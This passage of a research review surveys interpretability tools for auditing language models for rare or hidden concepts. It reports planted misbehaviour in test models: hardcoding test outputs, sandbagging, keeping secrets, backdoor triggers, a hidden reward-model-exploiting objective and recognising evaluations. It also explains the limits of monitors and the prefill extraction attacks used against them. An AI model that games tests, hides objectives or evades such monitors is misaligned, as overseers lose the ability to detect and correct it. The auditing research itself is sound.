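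The sparse autoencoder did help with one behaviour, scepticism towards laws on AI. In a model that had learned the behaviour from documents, the agent identified it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. Latents for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy, and the model's answers revealed the bias. Two of the prompting tools succeeded in 15 runs each, so the autoencoder was not necessary here.

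In another case, the agent failed to use a good clue. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the expected test results. The agent saw dictionary latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but it asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of testing for this kind of cheating. Better agents might miss fewer such clues, since Sheshadri and colleagues used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator.

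The tool's design may also work against rare concepts. It read the model's activations on 50 general questions and listed the 50 most active latents at each token. A language model then discarded the tokens where those latents had no common theme, because such lists are probably noise. If one latent pointed to the planted behaviour and the other 49 responded to grammar and formatting, the filter could discard that token and the relevant latent with it. The test is therefore better evidence of how useful this way of searching a dictionary is than of whether the dictionary contained the right latent.

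### Secrets that a model keeps

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, used a scoring rule that should suit rare concepts better. They trained models to keep one of three kinds of secret: a word that the model gives hints about, an encoded instruction in the prompt, or the user's gender. A smaller language model then tried to guess the secret. To choose which latents to show it, they calculated

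score = average activation × log(1 / firing frequency)

Suppose two latents have the same average activation in a conversation, but one normally fires on one in ten tokens and the other on one in a million. The rarer latent's score is six times as high, whereas the two would tie if ranked by average activation alone.

When the model answered ordinary questions, information from the sparse autoencoders made correct guesses about the model's secret more likely in most settings. The same kind of information from the original model generally didn't help, so the useful information came from the training that planted the secret. Lists of individual words worked better than descriptions of latents, which were often too broad to identify a particular secret.

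When investigators asked for the secret directly, the simplest attack was more effective. They wrote the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is", and let the model finish the sentence. Methods of this kind succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret knowledge. When that happens, investigators can't find the secret in the latents, however good the dictionary is.

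Their paper also shows how easily an audit can make interpretability look more effective than it is. In an earlier draft, the training data for the secret word and the user's gender contained no unrelated conversations. This biased the models' activations towards the secret, which made the internal methods unrealistically effective on the secret word. The researchers corrected this by adding ten times as many unrelated examples as secret-related ones. Most of the AuditBench models probably have some of the same bias, because Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour through narrow fine-tuning.

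### When prompting is not enough

Prompting methods don't always work best. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studied models that deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities. According to Sheshadri and colleagues' summary, investigators without access to the models' internals could not identify the sandbagging models. A sparse autoencoder would be most valuable in a case like this, but the investigators did not use one because training one for every model would have taken too much time and effort.

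The researchers tried sparse autoencoders after the game and remained divided on whether the autoencoders would have helped. Some of the most active latents on sandbagging models looked suspicious, but the investigators might also have seen suspicious latents on honest models. They couldn't have checked by comparing a model with its original version, which they did not have. Latents from separately trained dictionaries are also hard to compare, as the experiments with different seeds suggest.

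Anthropic describes CHIVE, a system from its fellowship programme that looks for surprising behaviours that no one planted in real models and tests explanations for them by editing the prompt. Agents with tools for reading activations predicted the results of these edits no better than agents that only read the conversation. But the prediction task starts after someone has noticed the behaviour, so it doesn't test whether such tools help anyone notice it.

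### Latents in system cards

Developers have also started to use latents when they assess their own models before release. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (a public report on the model's abilities and risks) lists sparse autoencoder features among the methods Anthropic experimented with in its alignment assessment. An outside summary of the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes more systematic use. According to the summary's page *Section 4b*, an automated process found latents for concepts such as reward hacking, deception and distress, and used them to monitor samples of the conversations the model produced during training.

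*White-Box Interpretability*, from the same summary, says Anthropic trained the dictionary on a version of the model that had been through some post-training. This should reduce the problem Kissane and colleagues found with refusal, where a dictionary trained on ordinary text lacked the latents that mattered in chat. The examples include latents for strategic manipulation, hidden backdoors in software and avoiding suspicion.

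People had already named most of these dangers, so this use is closer to monitoring than to a search for the unknown. It could still reveal something unexpected, for example if a latent for guilt fired during an apparently routine task. Nobody can calculate a success rate for such an assessment, because no one has a list of the problems it should have found. The auditing games provide such a list, but their problems are artificial.

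### Triggers that never appear

A larger or better-trained dictionary can still miss a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that depends on a planted trigger. A dictionary can't learn a latent for a trigger that is missing from its training data. Even if it has one, the latent won't activate unless the auditor's prompts contain the trigger.

The same limit applies to comparisons before and after fine-tuning. Suppose a latent's average activation rises by *d* on prompts with the trigger and doesn't change on others. If a share *q* of the examined prompts contain the trigger, the overall change is

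average change = q × d

which is zero when *q* is zero, however large *d* is. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, a sample of 100 prompts has only a 1 per cent chance of including it. Guessing is hopeless for an arbitrary phrase. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible sequences of three, so an auditor who tried a billion of them at random would have a one-in-a-million chance of finding the right one.

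*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied a harmless planted backdoor that makes the model Gaperon-8B switch to another language. Single latents often separated prompts with the trigger from similar prompts without it almost perfectly, especially when the dictionary's training data contained extra examples of the trigger. This is direct evidence that oversampling helps a dictionary pick out a planted phrase, at least when the researchers already know the phrase.

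The latents that best detected the trigger were not reliably the ones that caused the language switch. Removing selected latents suppressed the switch, and turning on latents associated with the trigger made the model switch languages on ordinary prompts, mainly into French. In principle, an auditor without the trigger could therefore find a latent that stays inactive in its absence, by forcing on each latent in turn and looking for strange behaviour. But an ordinary latent for French might well have the same effect in a model with no backdoor. Testing millions of latents would also produce many odd results unrelated to hidden behaviour.

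*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) also relies on having the trigger. Its method runs the same triggered prompts through a clean model and a backdoored version of it, then selects the latents whose activity differs most. This can help a developer understand or suppress a backdoor that someone has already found. Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes were built without the trigger, but they too could flag the backdoor only when the model received a triggering prompt.

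One AuditBench behaviour suggests a way to obtain the missing input. The model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. None of the tools that use the model's internals helped the agent find this, presumably because they were run on general questions that did not mention where the user worked. The agent did much better when it had the model write the user's side of many conversations. The model invented users from Anthropic, and the agent then made the same claim itself. With this method, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

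An auditor could run a dictionary on such conversations invented by the model, where latents for the trigger might fire. This depends on the model producing the trigger unprompted, and a user's employer is a far more natural thing to invent than an arbitrary string of tokens. AuditBench has no behaviour triggered by an arbitrary string, so its results don't show how often the method would work on such a trigger.

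## Comparing models and reading activations without a fixed dictionary

An auditor who has a model from both before and after fine-tuning can limit the search to what changed. A change can be large even if the concept behind it almost never occurs in web text. Other recent methods use no trained dictionary and instead describe activations in words or use the model's own neurons. With these methods, a rare concept may not have to compete for latents, but they can still miss it for other reasons.

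### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder is a kind of sparse autoencoder that can be trained on two models at once. Lindsey and colleagues proposed it in 2024. Researchers run the same text through both models and record an activation x from the original and y from the fine-tuned version. Each latent has one strength, fᵢ, but two directions, uᵢ for reconstructing x and vᵢ for reconstructing y. In the usual version, training minimizes the average over tokens of

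‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(‖uᵢ‖ + ‖vᵢ‖)

If uᵢ shrinks to almost zero and vᵢ does not, the latent seems to stand for something only the fine-tuned model represents. An analyst can read these latents first and ignore the rest, which shortens the search considerably.

However, concepts still compete for latents in a crosscoder, and new concepts are at a disadvantage. A latent for a concept of frequency p and strength r lowers the loss by p(r − λ/2)² in each model that represents the concept. A concept that fine-tuning introduced is in only one model, so it would have to be twice as frequent as a concept that both models represent with the same strength to lower the loss as much. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder and colleagues, 2025) mentions later work by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues on making crosscoders better at representing what is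 unique to one model.

The sparsity penalty can also create false differences. Suppose λ is 1, and a concept has a strength of 0.4 in the original model and 2 in the fine-tuned one. Because 0.4 is below λ/2, reconstructing the concept in the original model adds more to the penalty than it reduces the error. Training therefore shrinks uᵢ to zero, and the latent looks new even though fine-tuning only strengthened an existing concept. Minder and others had earlier found methodological problems in crosscoders and proposed improvements, then used crosscoders to study chat training. An analyst who finds an apparently new latent should check whether its direction is present in the original model's activations.

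Stage-wise model diffing, which Bricken and colleagues proposed in 2024, has a similar aim. It starts with a dictionary for the original model, continues training it on the fine-tuned model and tracks how the latents change. This avoids training a dictionary from scratch, but a rare new concept still has to occur often enough in the dictionary's training text to change a latent.

Aranguri and McGrath (2025) avoid dictionaries by amplifying the difference between the two models' predictions. In its simplest form, the calculation for each possible next token is

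amplified score = after + α (after − before)

where "before" and "after" are the scores that the two models give the token. Suppose fine-tuning raised the probability of a harmful response's first token from one in a million to one in ten thousand. With α = 1, its probability rises roughly another hundredfold, to about 1 per cent, and an auditor who samples a few hundred responses will probably see it. This helps with behaviour that is rare because the model seldom chooses it. It doesn't help with behaviour that depends on an unknown trigger.

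### Reading the difference directly

Minder and colleagues use an even simpler comparison, which they call the Activation Difference Lens. They run 10,000 random web texts through both models and subtract one model's activations from the other's at the middle layer. They then average the differences across texts at each of the first five token positions.

They interpret the averages in two ways. The first converts an average into a list of words, either by applying the model's final output step to it or by inserting it into a prompt that leads the model to name it. The second, steering, adds a scaled copy of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers ordinary questions.

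One of their test models had developed a preference for cats after fine-tuning on number sequences. A search of that data would have found no text about cats, but the words for the model's activation difference included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered the model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it produced a sentence about cat coffee.

The researchers tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The planted properties were false facts, harmful advice, a liking for cats and secret words. An AI agent based on GPT-5 tried to work out what each model had been trained on. With the word lists and steered answers, it was more than twice as good at identifying the broad subject as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. Some details remained hard to recover. For a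 model trained on false facts about baking cakes, one published answer described technical cooking instruction and scored three out of five.

This method doesn't rely on a limited set of latents that might leave out a rare concept, and the web texts don't have to mention the fine-tuning subject. But it only works if fine-tuning shifted the model's activations even on unrelated text. Suppose this shift has a length of 1, and other differences vary randomly with a typical length of 10. Averaging 10,000 texts reduces the random part to about 0.1, so the shift is easy to see. But if a change of length 10 occurs on only one of those texts, such as one that happens to contain a backdoor's trigger, it adds only 0.001 to the average, which is too small to detect against the remaining noise.

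### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

Minder and colleagues argue that their results may be unrealistically good. Narrow fine-tuning data usually has one subject in every example, so a model can lower its loss by always shifting towards that subject. When the researchers removed this shift from the fine-tuned models, predictions got worse on the fine-tuning data but better on unrelated text, as we would expect if the shift were overfitting.

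Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the shift, although in some cases the model then learned the intended behaviour less well. Real developers' fine-tuning data is also varied, so a dangerous behaviour learned from a small part of it may not produce this shift. The researchers warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may not represent models with broader training, such as chat training, well, and that other artefacts may remain even after mixing.

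Comparing models also requires a suitable earlier version. If a model learned about pathogens during its original training, the versions before and after chat training may represent that knowledge almost identically, in which case comparing them would not reveal it, even if it is dangerous.

### Turning an activation into text

Natural language autoencoders need no second model for comparison. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe two language models trained together at Anthropic. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description z of under 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average of

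‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to smaller errors.

This loss doesn't require readable text, and in early experiments some verbalizers wrote gibberish. The researchers therefore start both modules as copies of the model under study and first train them on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They also add a penalty that keeps the verbalizer's writing from drifting too far. After training on the summaries, the modules explain 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations, and after the full training they explain 60 to 80 per cent. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduces accuracy only slightly, so the descriptions don't seem to rely on a hidden code.

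The verbalizer doesn't need a separate unit for each rare concept because it can describe one by combining words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁰ sequences of four tokens, compared with 34 million latents in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. Most of these sequences are nonsense, but a description such as "makes a virus spread more easily" takes up no capacity when it isn't in use. The verbalizer may also be able to describe concepts that the model stores in nonlinear form, which a sparse autoencoder or a linear probe could miss.

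Frequency still matters in training, because a concept that occurs once per billion tokens hardly affects the average loss. But the verbalizer doesn't have to learn the concept from those few occurrences. It is a copy of the model, so it can probably already describe many of the concepts the model has learned, and training on common concepts may teach it to describe activations in general. Whether that skill extends to rare concepts needs to be tested.

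The verbalizer may also omit a concept because it contributes little to the activation. The researchers scale every activation to a length of one. If a concept contributes a perpendicular component of length 0.1, it makes up 1 per cent of the squared length, and naming it can reduce the squared error by at most 0.01. Since the descriptions leave 20 to 40 per cent of the variance unexplained, omitting this concept could leave the reward nearly unchanged.

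### An audit without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the hidden-objective game again to test whether descriptions can reveal something missing from the training text. Their target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the same hidden objective. Its training data included documents that presented 52 reward-model biases as the findings of an invented Oxford study, and further training taught it to act on 47 of those biases.

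Earlier work on this game gives unusually direct evidence about dictionaries and rare concepts. Auditing agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the target, but they failed when the autoencoder's data lacked the documents about the study. Because the target had learned the concept, the failure suggests a problem with the dictionary. It also suggests that some of the earlier successes were in effect an indirect search of the incriminating documents.

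In the new test, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder on activations from the same layer, using general data that excluded those documents. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the target. To succeed, it had to establish that the target had learned that its odd behaviours matched documented flaws in reward models. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* (2026), agents with the natural language autoencoder but no access to training data succeeded in 12 per cent of runs, while agents with only conversation or sparse autoencoder tools essentially never did.

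The two tools found different things. The sparse autoencoder had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the general idea of reward-model bias. In a typical winning run, the agent got the target to show one of these habits and then found descriptions of it as a known reward-model bias, some of which mentioned the Oxford study by name.

This is the best evidence here that a method can find a concept missing from its own training data. However, the verbalizer started as a copy of the target, which had learned from the documents, so the concept was already in the verbalizer's weights. This is a legitimate advantage, because an auditor can copy a real target in the same way. As in the original game, though, the concept was far from rare in the target's training data.

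A 12 per cent success rate is also low, and someone would still have to tell the successes from the failures. The rate isn't directly comparable with those of earlier audits because the researchers extended the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which earlier rules undervalued. They checked the new rules against 22 reports they graded by hand.

The result also depended on the choice of layer. The successful version used a layer just before the middle of the model. The output of versions trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual habits but not reward models. An auditor looking for an unknown problem can't know in advance which layer will reveal it.

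When agents could search the target's original training documents, they often found the Oxford study almost immediately, and the descriptions didn't help. The method is therefore most useful to an auditor who lacks the training data or doesn't know what to search for.

### Invented details

The verbalizer often makes false claims. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave it activations from text about Korean history, it named a historical source that the text didn't mention. The Decoder reports that claims about general topics were right about 64 per cent of the time, but claims about specific details such as quotations and numbers were right only 24 per cent. The rate of false claims stayed roughly level during training, so more training may not solve the problem.

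An auditor looking for a rare concept often needs the specific details. A description might correctly identify the topic as virology but include a false claim about an attempt to make a virus more transmissible, or it might mention only virology when there was a real attempt. The auditor can easily check claims about the input against the text, but has no such record for checking claims about what the model is planning.

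Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so the researchers give them more weight. Removing a true claim from a description also tends to harm reconstruction more than removing a false one, but this effect is too noisy to show whether an individual claim is true. Both checks work less well for a rare concept that appears weakly on a single token, because it can't recur and contributes little to reconstruction.

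The method also takes too much computation for routine monitoring. Describing each activation takes about 500 tokens, so reading a million tokens of conversation would require generating 500 million. In tests of whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being evaluated, the researchers read only 50 random tokens from each transcript. On a blackmail scenario, they detected this recognition less often than it was openly stated in the model's responses, partly because the statement took up a small part of a long response. If a concept is readable on 10 of 5,000 tokens, a random sample of 50 has about a 10 per cent chance of including one of them.

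Still, the method has helped explain a problem that nobody planted. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. The descriptions showed that the model represented the user as, for example, a native Russian speaker well before it began to answer. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples with translated prompts and untranslated responses. The descriptions did not reveal the behaviour itself, which the researchers already knew about.

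Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model can't put some of its information into words. A verbalizer might be unable to describe a backdoor trigger that a probe or sparse autoencoder could detect. Their audit didn't test this, because the hidden objective was easy to state in English.

### Words the model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) introduced a cheaper readout in July 2026. The Jacobian lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in one list changes when each number in another changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues compute how a small change to an activation h at one layer affects the final layer, at the same token and all later ones. They average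 the result over positions and 1,000 ordinary prompts to get one matrix, J, for each layer. The word scores are then

scores = W · norm(Jh)

where W is the matrix that the model already uses to turn its final activation into a score for every token, and "norm" is its usual rescaling step. The highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words for the activation. Averaging over many prompts separates a general readiness to mention something from the effect of one particular context.

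No training step assigns these directions to concepts. Every token in the vocabulary has one, even if it never appears in the 1,000 prompts, so rare tokens aren't left out. But the vocabulary is also a fixed list, and a rare concept may have no token. The directions for rare tokens may also be poor if the model learned little about those tokens.

In tests on Anthropic's models, the lists included words that were missing from both the input and the output:

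| Situation | Words in the readout |
|---|---|
| Alignment tests, during strategic reasoning | "leverage", "manipulation" |
| Alignment tests that the model seemed to recognise as tests | "fake", "fictional" |
| A model trained to exploit reward-model biases | "reward", "bias" |
| A model trained to write malicious code | "secretly", "trick" |

Removing the representations behind "fake" and "fictional" could bring out malicious behaviour that the tests had missed. This suggests that the readout can identify representations that affect behaviour. However, the two models in the last rows were trained to misbehave, so their traces may also be unusually strong.

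A concept that no single word names would show up indirectly, if at all. "Modifying a pathogen" might produce the words "virus", "mutation" and "laboratory", but vaccine research might produce them too. An arbitrary trigger phrase has no word that sums it up. Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions for words and phrases of several tokens, but someone would first have to think of the phrase.

Averaging can also hide a concept that affects the model's output only in rare contexts. If an activation pattern makes a word much more likely in one context in 10,000 and has no effect in the others, its average effect is one ten-thousandth of its effect in that context. A sample of 1,000 prompts would probably contain no such context.

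Most of a model's features lie outside the small set this method reads. Gurnee and colleagues found that when they suppressed that set, a model could still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, but had trouble with more complex reasoning. The readout may therefore be good at showing a plan that takes several steps of reasoning but poor at showing a harmful habit the model carries out automatically.

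### Going back to neurons

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field gave up on single neurons too early. He claims that most neurons in large models have one main job. Neurons look polysemantic, he says, mainly because researchers had poor tools and looked for the wrong kinds of meaning, rather than because of superposition.

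Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects pointed, V-like shapes. Hindustan Times reports that it also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face. He calls the underlying process "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones. One language neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and later "do it yourself".

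Cammarata's preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B examined "neuron poles", presumably the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activity. According to estimates quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, about 90 per cent of these poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Cammarata reports similar results for larger models, including Kimi K3.

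In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata worked on could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Mowshowitz points out that this figure and the later 90 per cent aren't directly comparable. For a closer comparison, Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata used modern AI tools to re-examine 500 random GPT-2 XL neurons and judged that about 70 per cent had one main meaning. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, and a technical companion paper is still to come.

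Neurons are part of the model, so using them avoids training a dictionary that might leave out a rare concept. But the model also has a limited number of neurons, and its training may not give a rare concept its own neuron.

A neuron can also have a clear function without being useful for detecting a particular concept. The V-shape neuron responds to cats, but it would make a poor cat detector. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. The looser the definition, the weaker a high percentage of "clean" neurons is as evidence that an analyst can tell vaccine research from an attempt to make a virus more dangerous.

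Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Cammarata's view that researchers should ask what a neuron lets through and blocks, rather than which noun it stands for. This approach might make neurons more useful for understanding how a model produces dangerous behaviour. Labels based on examples would also be less informative, since two neurons that fire on similar text could have opposite effects.

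Rare concepts could be hidden in a neuron's offshoots or its weak activations. Suppose a neuron fires on one token in a thousand for its main function and on one in ten million for an offshoot. An analyst who reads 1,000 random firings has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing the offshoot. An analyst who reads only the strongest firings may have no chance of seeing it if its activations are always weak. In either case, the neuron would correctly be classed as having one main function.

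Nanda also worries that understanding some of what a neuron does will not guarantee a complete picture. He suggests that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. If each neuron does have one main job, a model has to represent most rare concepts as combinations of neurons, because it has far fewer neurons than things to represent. As with latents, there are far too many combinations to check them all.

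Cammarata expects the problem to become easier as researchers explain more of a network, because each explanation limits what the neighbouring neurons could be doing. He argues that mapping the whole network may be easier than isolating a vague concept such as deception. If a later neuron responds only when the neurons for pointed objects and socks fire together, an analyst could find it by following the connections instead of testing every pair. This would help with Nanda's example if that later neuron exists and its explanation covers the rare case. At Cammarata's estimate of 2 to 4 per cent, a model with a million neuron poles would still have 20,000 to 40,000 unexplained, and nobody knows whether these are more likely than the others to represent rare concepts.
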